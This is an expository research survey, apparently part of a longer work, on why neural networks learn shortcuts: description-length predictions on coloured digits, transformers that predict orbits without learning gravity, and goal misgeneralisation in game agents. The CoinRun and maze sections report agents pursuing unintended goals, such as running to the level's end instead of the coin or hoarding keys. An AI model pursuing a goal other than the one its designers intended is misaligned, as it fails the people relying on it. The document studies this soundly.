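These experiments establish a tendency but don't measure how much evidence it takes to overcome it. Marty and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate that amount in advance. In their version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, the network has to classify each digit as either below five or five and above. The digit's shape determines its label, except where the experimenters add errors. Colour is correlated with the label, but changing a digit's colour would not change its label.

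The pictures come from two environments. In one, pictures labelled "below five" are green and the others are red; in the other, the colours are reversed. If half the pictures come from each environment, colour alone does not predict the label. If three quarters come from the first, a classifier that uses only colour is right 75 per cent of the time.

Some versions of the task add a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right-hand edge of the picture. Each environment has its own bank of K random patterns, so the watermark identifies which environment a picture comes from. The watermark alone doesn't help predict the label, but the watermark and colour together determine it exactly. A network can use this cue only by learning which of the 2K patterns belong to which environment, so the experimenters can make the cue more complex by raising K.

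In the main test of colour against shape, three quarters of the pictures came from one environment, the labels had no errors and there were no watermarks. A quarter of the pictures contradicted the colour rule, so the two models did not fit the data equally well. The experiment therefore measures how long a short model is still preferred despite evidence against it.

### Measuring length by sending labels

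A trained network has no obvious description length. Listing its parameters would give the same length whether it had learned colour or shape. Marty and colleagues instead used prequential coding, which measures the information in a model through the predictions it makes while learning.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using Alice, who has pictures and their labels, and Bob, who has only the pictures. Both start with identical copies of an untrained network and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice encodes the first label using the network's prediction, so sending it takes −log₂ p bits if the network gave that label probability p. Both then train their copies on that example, and Alice encodes the next label using the updated prediction. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained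 network as Alice, although she never sent him any of its parameters.

Some of those bits tell Bob only what even the finished network could not have predicted. Subtracting them leaves the cost of the model itself:

L(model) ≈ Σ [log₂ p_final(label) − log₂ p_then(label)].

Here p_then is the probability the network gave each label just before training on it, p_final is the probability the finished network gives it, and the sum is over all examples. On a graph of bits per label, L(model) is the area between the learning curve and its final level. By this measure, a model is short if the network learns it from few examples.

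In an invented example, suppose the cost per label falls steadily from 1 bit to 0 over the first 1,000 examples when only colour is informative, and over the first 13,000 when only shape is. The triangles under these two lines have areas of 500 and 6,500 bits, so the shape model is 6,000 bits longer.

To measure each feature separately, Marty and colleagues made datasets with all the other features randomly shuffled. Retraining after each label would have taken far too long, so they trained new networks on larger and larger sets and used each one to encode the next block of labels. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. The method also produces partly trained versions of each model, which may have learned only the crude outlines of the digits. These versions have shorter descriptions but predict less well, and they also count as candidates under the theory.

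### The price of an exception

For a shortcut and a robust model, the idealised learner's crossover comes at

N* = (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust),

where D is again the average number of excess bits per example.

With error-free labels, the robust model wastes no bits, so D_robust = 0. If the shortcut is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the best it can do is to give its own answer a probability of 1 − ε. It then wastes on average

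−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits per example. A gap of 6,000 bits between the models leads to the following crossovers.

| Shortcut is wrong | Excess bits per example | Crossover | Exceptions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 0.811 | about 7,400 examples | about 1,850 |
| 10% of the time | 0.469 | about 12,800 examples | about 1,280 |
| 1% of the time | 0.081 | about 74,000 examples | about 740 |
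| never | 0 | none | 0 |

When exceptions are rare, fewer of them are needed to get rid of the shortcut, because each one is more surprising. An exception takes 3.3 bits to encode if the shortcut is wrong 10 per cent of the time and 6.6 bits if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. But rare exceptions also take longer to accumulate, so more examples are needed overall. A designer with only 20,000 examples could therefore get rid of the shortcut by raising the share of exceptions from 1 to 10 per cent, without collecting more data.

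The formula may also explain why some networks trained by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues kept using a simple but less predictive feature. In their dataset, the simple feature gives no information about the 10 per cent of examples that fall in a middle range. A classifier that uses it can recognise those examples and give each label a probability of one half. This adds 1 bit for each such example, or 0.1 bits per example on average. It therefore takes ten examples to offset each extra bit needed to describe a classifier that uses the more predictive feature, and a gap of 6,000 bits would take 60,000 examples. Such a network would contradict the theory only if it kept using the simple feature beyond the crossover.

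### Predicted and observed crossovers

Marty and colleagues tested in two ways which features their trained networks relied on. They ran the networks on pictures in which only one feature still matched the label, and they shuffled one feature at a time among the test pictures and measured the drop in accuracy. The observed crossover is the number of training examples at which shuffling the digits begins to lower accuracy more than shuffling the colours, or the equivalent for watermarks. The predicted crossover is calculated from the measured lengths and error rates.

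Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise in the colours and labels and with watermark banks of different sizes. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed crossovers was 0.976. They also report that the points lie close to the line where prediction equals observation. The correlation alone would not show this, because it could be high even if every prediction were twice the observed value. Noisier colours made the networks stop relying on colour sooner, and larger banks delayed the use of watermarks, as the formula implies.

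The match was less close around the crossover, where the idealised learner switches entirely from colour to shape but the real networks shifted gradually. Near that point, a network can use some of the information about shape and still benefit from colour.

These networks pass the pixels through two hidden layers and return a label, which doesn't require them to search through options or represent an objective. Their reliance on colour is the same kind of shortcut as identifying a water bird by the water behind it. It shows that a wrong model can be favoured for its shorter description even without an internal optimiser, but not that an agent would acquire a goal in this way. In reinforcement learning, the analogous trade-off is between complexity and lost reward.

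### When more data makes the classifier worse

A preference for simplicity can also favour the causal model. In their second main test, Marty and colleagues drew equally from the two environments, so colour alone was useless, and they reversed 15 per cent of the labels at random. A classifier that read the digits perfectly could be right at most 85 per cent of the time. But they assigned the colours after reversing the labels, so a classifier that combined colour with the watermark could be right every time. With 50 patterns in each bank, learning that combination took more examples than learning the shapes of the digits.

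Here the causal model is shorter but less accurate in training. It needs 0.61 more bits per example than the other model, so if the other model were 6,000 bits longer, their total description lengths would be equal at about 9,800 examples. Beyond that point, more data favours the longer model, which would fail if the watermarks were new or the colours followed another rule. Marty and colleagues observed this pattern in their networks, whose reliance on the digit rose, peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then fell as they began to use the watermarks.

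Both kinds of crossover can occur in one task, with a range between them in which the causal model wins. For an invented example, let colour be right 75 per cent of the time and shape 90 per cent, and let the three models take 500, 6,500 and 26,500 bits. Shape overtakes colour at

6,000 / (0.811 − 0.469) ≈ 17,500 examples,

and the watermark model overtakes shape at

20,000 / 0.469 ≈ 42,600 examples.

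A developer would get the causal model by stopping at 30,000 examples, but not by collecting 100,000. Early stopping and small datasets might therefore sometimes improve robustness, but a developer would need to know roughly where the range lies to use this. The usual accuracy test would not help find it, because the watermark model scores highest on new pictures from the same environments.

### How much the match explains

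Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to explanations of this kind, partly because description length depends on the encoding. They also know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good predictions on new data. They mainly dispute the claim that networks generalise well because they find simple models. Marty and colleagues don't need that claim, since their theory predicts which model a network will learn and leaves open whether that model is good. The objection about encoding still applies to them, because their theory needs one to measure description length.

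How description length is measured matters even in the paper's own task. A program could list one bank of 50 watermarks in 50 × 32 = 1,600 bits, assign every other pattern to the second environment, and use a short rule to combine the result with the colour. A program that reads handwriting might well be longer. The fragile model could therefore be shorter in an ordinary programming language, in which case the theory would predict that the networks never prefer shape. The theory predicts their behaviour correctly because it measures length by how easily the same kind of network learns the model.

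This is close to circular, because it may mean only that networks learn first what they learn fastest. The experiment is still informative, because Marty and colleagues measured each feature on its own and then predicted what would happen when the features competed, and competition could have changed the result. Once colour explains most of the labels, for instance, a network has fewer errors left from which to learn about shape, which might have delayed the switch well beyond the predicted point. The formula also gives a specific number of examples, which could easily have been wrong. However, the experiment doesn't provide a reason, independent of the network, why colour should have a shorter description than shape.

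The measure also depends on what the network has already learned. Donoway and colleagues define a closely related quantity that depends on the training procedure and the starting parameters. They use it to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. If a network already represents shapes well, a few labels may be enough to connect them to the task, and the shape model will then have a short description. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data could lead networks to use robust features with smaller datasets. A gap of 6,000 bits in an untrained network is therefore weak evidence about the gap in a large pretrained one.

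Marty and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation, that their candidate models use separate features. Suppose a fourth model in the invented example used shape and colour together and took 7,000 bits. It would waste about 0.40 bits per example, against 0.47 for shape alone, and would overtake the pure shape model after about 7,100 examples. The mixed model would already be the better choice by the time there were enough examples to justify the length of the shape model, so the pure shape model would never be the best choice. In this case, the mixed model would still follow shape whenever the two cues disagreed, so it would give the same answers as the shape model and only its confidence would suffer when the colours changed. If colour were the more reliable cue in training, the mixed model would follow colour instead.

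Most photographs contain many partly informative cues that don't separate as neatly as a digit and its colour. In a photograph of a duck, for example, it isn't obvious how to shuffle the background while leaving the light on the feathers unchanged, and unless this can be done, the two description lengths can't be measured separately. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier experiments relied on partly artificial pictures because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a "feature". They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer.

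## Transformers that predict orbits without learning gravity

In the main digit experiment, the causally wrong model was also the shorter one. Planetary motion looks like the reverse case, because the true law fits on one line:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but it did not apply this law when they gave it new tasks that depend on gravity. We might expect a learner that prefers short descriptions to find the law. If the true model was the shorter one, the third premise of the argument from short models fails here, and something else has to explain what the network learned.

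### Ten million solar systems

Each training sequence describes one simulated solar system with one to ten planets. It lists the coordinates of the planets and their sun at intervals of one week in half the sequences and six months in the rest. The simulation leaves out the planets' weak pull on one another. Coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU; the Earth is 1 AU from the Sun). Vafa and colleagues divided this range into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token, the unit of a transformer's input and output. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences, totalling 20 billion tokens, only to predict the next token.

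The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it was not trained on. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller, though this figure has a wide margin of uncertainty.

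### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested how the network extrapolates from very little data, because accurate predictions of position don't show how the network arrives at them. They call this test an inductive-bias probe.

1. Choose the model of the world to test for, and define its state, meaning everything that matters for what happens next. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
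2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For the orbits there were 100 tasks of 100 examples each, and the answers were linear functions of the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how closely their predictions for one input match their predictions for another.
5. Compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state as its input.

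A network that works from the state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states, whichever task it has just learned. The probe tests for this consistency rather than for correct answers, because 100 examples leave many acceptable ways to extrapolate. The orbit network did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

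Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. After training on 20 million games, a transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. But its copies had trouble telling boards apart. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), they scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves and only 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the wrong reconstructions often had the same set of legal moves as the real board.

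A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. An untrained transformer scored 0.84 at telling Othello boards apart, against 0.62 overall for the trained one, and the two were equally good at treating identical boards alike. Yet when both learned the new task of predicting which player had more discs, the trained transformer reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. Across five types of network, the probe's scores correlated with success on such tasks, though the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and the measure.

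### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested the orbit network more directly by training it to predict the force on a planet. They first gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and looked for a formula that fit its predictions, using symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of variables, constants and operations. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each.

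| Sample | Formula that the search found for F, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance, and none of them can vary by more than a factor of 1.9, whatever the masses. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, they found the inverse-square law in all five samples.

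The five formulas disagree, although all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If one short formula had governed the network's predictions, the search should have found it repeatedly, as it did for the oracle, so the disagreement is good evidence that no such formula exists. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but the disagreement is only weak evidence that the network contains five laws. The formulas also don't show that the network learned something longer than the truth, because four of the five are shorter than Newton's law. If each variable, constant and operation counts as one symbol, Newton's law takes eight symbols in the search's vocabulary, and those four take between four and seven.

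The force test may also be flawed, because the oracle received the masses but the network had to work from the positions. A planet's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow practically the same orbit although the forces on them differ. The experiments limit this problem in three ways. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. In the larger test, the training data included two true force values from every test orbit. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions around each other reveal both masses, and its predictions still gave a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

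Having the law in the training data is not enough either. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) orbits of 450 positions, with the true force at ten of them. The models' estimates of the force at the remaining positions were mostly poor, although the models had trained on large amounts of text about physics. However, the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the models first had to recognise that the problem was about gravity.

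### What makes a transformer Keplerian or Newtonian

Kepler described orbits by their geometry, and Newton later explained them by a force. A network could predict a planet's path as Kepler would, by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing along it, or as Newton would, by calculating the force at its present position. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks for the design and training choices that lead a transformer to each method.

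They began with the bins. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for two distant ones, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and tried to read each token's coordinate from its internal representation with a linear formula. The R² was only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, from which the network could hardly calculate a distance to the sun. In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that

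1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33,

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data if the map is to stay equally good.

The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up as the network predicts from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training, and the network learned to tolerate such errors. With the best amount of noise, networks using ordinary numbers beat those using bins at every training set size.

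Even then the network did not learn Newtonian gravity. The context length, which is the number of past positions the network could use, determined whether it did. Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover either the force or the parameters of the ellipse from the network's internal activity.

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
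| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next one, because they give the planet's location and velocity. But networks with longer contexts predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to fitting an ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

These networks had an easier task than Vafa's. Each sequence contained one planet, the interval between positions never changed, and every star had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The measurements show what information can be read from a network, which may not be the information it uses to make predictions. An R² of 0.9 is far from zero, so each network also encoded a rough version of the other description.

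An inverse-square force produces exactly Kepler's ellipses, so the two models make the same predictions for undisturbed orbits. Their predictions would differ after an intervention, such as a rocket giving the planet a sudden push. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until all 100 came after the push. A network that uses only the last two positions would be right again as soon as both came after it. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism can work in conditions far outside the training data.

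### Why the network did not learn a one-line law

Part of the answer is that the one line is not a complete predictor. It gives a force, and the network had to output a position. For short intervals, a second line does the conversion:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (interval)².

A six-month interval is too long for this, because the Earth would be on the other side of its orbit by then. A predictor would have to take many small steps or solve the equations of the ellipse.

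Weekly intervals create a different difficulty. For a planet 10 AU from a star like the Sun, gravity shifts the next position by only about 0.00015 AU from where a straight line through the last two would put it. The bins are 0.014 AU wide, about a hundred times that shift, and more than three quarters of the simulated orbits are larger than 10 AU. The last two positions therefore contain almost no information about gravity, so the network has to combine many positions, as curve fitting does.

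One explanation of the result is that the law is short in algebra but long in the network's own terms. Algebra has symbols for distance and division, while the network starts with 7,000 unrelated tokens for each coordinate. To build a map of space, it has to put these tokens in order, which takes log₂(7,000!), or about 79,000 bits, for each axis. That is a lot compared with a line of algebra, but little compared with 20 billion training tokens. An ellipse also requires a map of space, so the extra bits can't explain why a network would learn Kepler's model rather than Newton's. At most, they could explain why it would learn piecemeal rules instead of either model. And when the network was given plain coordinates, which already provide the map, long contexts still led to ellipses.

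The training objective explains more, because it rewarded only correct positions. A network that computed forces gained no advantage over one that reached the same positions by another method. When positions are coarse or noisy, a method that uses the whole history can even do better. The Othello networks fit this account, since they were worst at distinguishing boards that have the same legal next moves. But the objective can't fully explain the Othello results, because working out which moves will be legal later requires knowing more than which moves are legal now.

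Optimisation may also have failed to reach a better solution. The network's poor map of space supports this explanation, since a good map would presumably have helped with any geometric method. But Liu and colleagues obtained nearly perfect representations of the force with ordinary training and a context of two positions, so gradient descent can find them in at least one simple setting. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network of another type that recovered the law of gravitation from orbits after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. A researcher could test whether optimisation failed by starting a long-context network from a Newtonian solution and continuing to train it. If it stayed Newtonian with equally low error, the original network had probably just failed to find that solution, whereas a drift towards ellipses would mean that the training favoured them.

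The best-supported explanation is that the networks had a poor map of space and were trained on an objective that didn't favour forces. The evidence doesn't establish that they learned a longer model instead of a shorter one, because neither team measured the length of either model in bits. In a plane, describing an ellipse and a planet's place on it takes four numbers, the same as describing the planet's position and velocity. The orbit networks also pursue no goal. They calculate the next position from past ones in a fixed way, without searching over options, so the failure doesn't require an internal optimiser.

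### Simpler in which language?

Defending the third premise by saying that whatever the transformer learned must have been simple for a transformer makes the premise circular, because the same defence is available for any result. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes the general method, which gives a model a code word of about −log₂ p bits if the learner assigned it probability p before seeing any data. The models with the highest prior probability then have the shortest descriptions by construction. Applied to the orbit networks, this method would make ellipses simpler for a context of 100 positions and forces simpler for a context of two. It would then be true that each network learned the simpler model, but this would not have predicted which model either network would learn.

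A small example of theirs shows how little the data can do about this. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, with arithmetic modulo 19 (only the remainder after division by 19 counts). It gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for 0. But

f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

fits the three observations too, and gives 9 for 0. The straight line belongs to the family a₁x + a₀, which has 19² = 361 members. The cubic belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361. In a language where every formula begins with x³ − 4x² unless it says otherwise, the cubic is the shorter of the two.

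Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues point to the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α. Any number of points can be placed so that, however they are labelled, some value of α sorts them correctly into two classes, because the digits of α can encode the labels. They conclude that the choice of language is part of a learner's inductive bias.

Sterkenburg makes a similar objection to the idea that neural networks approximate Solomonoff's predictor, the weighted average of all computable predictors discussed with the heater example. Any computable prediction method counts as a finite approximation of Solomonoff's predictor on some suitably designed universal machine. The claim that networks approximate it therefore has no content until someone specifies the machine.

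Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the description language, and they propose choosing the language according to what information the learner can already access. They model a learner's "information vantage point" as a universal computer that can look things up in a store of existing information. The description length of some data is then the length of the shortest program that produces it on that computer. The text of *Hamlet* takes a long program if the learner has to spell it out, but a short one if the learner knows where to find a copy. They prove that a predictor can beat Solomonoff's method from a given vantage point by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the predictor's code but not in the store, plus a constant.

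On this view, gravity has a short description for a physicist with a library but may have a long one for an untrained transformer. The engineer fixes the system's store of information before learning begins, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit what the system learned. But the theorem concerns an ideal learner with unlimited computing time and doesn't predict which of two tied models a real network will reach. It also measures success only by prediction, so Kepler's and Newton's models would still tie on undisturbed orbits. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that functions computable by much narrower networks occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. They leave open whether this preference extends to short programs in general and what it means for practical training.

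The best reply to the objection is to choose a measure of complexity, apply it, and then make a prediction that could turn out false. Mingard and colleagues did this when they compared random networks with a standard compression method. There was no obvious reason why the functions that networks produce most often should also be easy to compress with a program written for other purposes. Sterkenburg reports that the networks' preference for compressible functions held for different ways of drawing the parameters, and that other measures of complexity gave similar results. An arbitrary description language would not have worked as well. For example, scrambling the order of the 128 outputs that define each function would make many of the networks' frequent functions hard to compress, and much of the correlation would disappear. Sterkenburg calls the finding interesting and possibly significant,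 but only a starting point, because it identifies one particular bias and leaves open which kinds of data that bias suits. Identifying the bias is still most of what is needed for a claim about what networks learn, as opposed to whether they learn well.

Prequential coding, as used on the coloured digits, also fixes the description language in advance. A researcher could apply it to orbits by measuring how many bits a transformer needs to learn the force and how many to learn the ellipse at several context lengths, then predicting the context length at which networks switch from one to the other. Algebraic notation is fixed too, but a researcher who used it to measure description length would have wrongly predicted that a transformer trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits would use the inverse-square law to predict forces.

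## Game agents trained on a coin and on coloured shapes

Unlike a network that predicts orbits, an agent in a game can pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A program generates the levels, and the coin is the only source of reward. In the original game, the coin is at the far right of every level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned the same reward, although nobody had planned this.

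### The coin at the end of the level

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it bumped into it by chance. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is an early version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

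In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a policy that ignores the coin and cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from dying less often. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong's team were promoting their own company's training method, but these figures concern an ordinary agent and don't depend on that method.

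Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. The more training levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test.

An agent that always runs right loses little reward if the coin has been moved in only a few training levels. If it misses 41 per cent of the moved coins, as Armstrong's agent did, and 2 per cent of training levels have one, it loses about 0.8 per cent of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward is vulnerable to goal misgeneralisation when the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. Training only gets close to the best average, and a policy with the wrong goal may be close enough. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead, where regret is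 the shortfall from the best possible result. A level in which the agent runs past the coin then counts in full, however rare such levels are. The theorem about average reward shows that a policy with the wrong goal can survive training. It doesn't show why training would arrive at that policy rather than the intended one, which is what a preference for short descriptions is supposed to explain.

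### The wall and the direction

The CoinRun agent has two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the next move. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training procedure uses this estimate to evaluate the actor's moves. After training, the agent uses only the actor to play.

Koch and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, then kept going right.

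So three goals (the coin, the wall and the rightward direction) fit the training equally well, and the actor and critic, two outputs of the same system, learned different ones. This may be because they have different tasks. The actor only needs a direction, but the critic has to estimate how near the reward is, which requires a landmark to measure from, and the wall works as well as the coin. If this explanation is right, the shortest sufficient model depends on what the model has to produce. However, the explanation came after the result, and nobody has tested it.

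The wall test also bears on whether the agent contains an optimiser. The agent would have stopped at the wall if it had been searching for moves that led to states its critic rated highly, but it did not stop. The critic was the obvious place to look for a represented objective, and that objective did not control the agent's moves. Koch and colleagues say their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimisation. Settling whether such an agent contains a goal elsewhere would take evidence from inside the network.

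### Was going right the shorter goal?

People discussing the result online have suggested explaining it by counting parameters. Any successful CoinRun agent must be able to jump gaps and avoid monsters. An agent that seeks the coin must also recognise it, work out where it is and change course. Going right requires none of these extra abilities, so it constrains fewer of the network's parameters. In a network with three parameters, a behaviour that fixes one of them leaves a plane of suitable settings, while a behaviour that fixes two leaves only a line. Training is more likely to find a setting on the plane.

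This is a geometrical version of the simplicity prior. If each parameter a behaviour depends on has to lie within 1 per cent of its range, each one divides the share of suitable settings by 100, or log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. If recognising and following the coin took ten more parameters than moving right, the region of settings that produce coin-seeking would be smaller by a factor of 10²⁰, or 66 bits.

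Koch and colleagues offered a similar hypothesis, that the agent learned to go right because doing so is simple in terms of its actions. They did not measure how simple each behaviour is, either by the parameters it needs or by the bits it takes to learn. The figure of ten parameters above is therefore invented, and the real difference could be much larger or smaller.

The order in which the agent learns things could produce the same result. Early in training, well before it can recognise a coin, an agent that happens to move right more often will reach more coins. Reward then strengthens this tendency. Once the agent reaches nearly every coin this way, learning to notice coins adds almost no reward. It would therefore end up running right even if some coin-seeking policy had the shorter complete description. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could first train an agent on moved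 coins until it sought them anywhere, then continue training on ordinary levels. The agent should gradually come to ignore the coin if the size of the region determines the result, and should keep seeking coins if the order of learning does.

In another experiment by Koch and colleagues, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys shown in its inventory display. Description length doesn't obviously explain this behaviour. "Collect keys" and "open chests" each require the agent to recognise one kind of object, so there is little reason to think that one is much shorter. Koch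 and colleagues suggest instead that keys gave the agent more frequent feedback than chests did.

### Yellow gems and red lines

CoinRun tests whether an agent pursues an object or a position. Koch and colleagues instead tested two features of one object, colour and shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In an earlier variant, an agent trained on yellow gems almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Both results suggest that the agents favoured colour over shape, which would follow from the argument from short models if colour takes fewer bits to detect.

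Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the first test. The agent sees a picture reduced from 512 pixels wide to 64, and in the larger mazes an object shrinks to a few pixels or disappears. In a sample of 100 levels, the reduction made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. If the two disappear independently, an agent with no preference that goes to the only object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would choose the gem 65 per cent of the time. The observed rate of 89 per cent is still higher, but much of the apparent preference for colour could arise because the gem is visible more often.

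Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze, five squares by five, in which the agent could see both shapes. They trained over 1,000 agents in it, mostly in batches of 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. In the first batch, most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line.

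Their explanation lies in how a computer stores colours. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is full red plus full green, so a network can detect a yellow line from the red values alone or from the green values alone. Suppose it uses green. A red line on a black background has a green value of zero, so the network can't detect it and the agent goes to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for colour. A green line has the same shape and green value as the yellow line in training, so the same agent goes to it instead of the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape.

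The agents' other choices partly support this. Those that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to a red line, and the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second. One agent, however, ranked the green line first, the red line second and the yellow gem last. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red values carry information. They expected no misgeneralisation and could not explain why the agents then split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

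In any language that treats red and green alike, a detector that reads the red values is as long as one that reads the green values, so a simplicity prior gives them equal weight. The agents did split roughly evenly when choosing between a red and a green line. The prior is therefore compatible with the results, but it doesn't explain what any particular agent learned.

If training picked policies with probability 2^−L, the splits would also limit how much the behaviours could differ in length. A nine-to-one split between two behaviours would correspond to a difference of 3.2 bits. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and that frequency would correspond to about 9 bits. A 40-bit difference, like the invented one for red doors, would give the same result in every run. But these figures are not evidence for the prior, because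 the lengths are inferred from the frequencies.

### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities across many cases where several goals fit the training equally well. Their agents move through eight-by-eight mazes towards an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained eight copies of each agent, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in all. Only the target object was present in training, so an agent that had learned to find red crosses could have been following the colour, the shape or both.

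For the tests they added green and two new shapes, which makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and Brown and Young counted how often it reached each object first. They summarised these choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent picks A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

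so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They fitted the 24 scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly identified the object that the agent reached more often in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs. This figure leaves out near-ties and covers all 298 agents in the study, most of which trained with an additional, unrewarded object in the maze.

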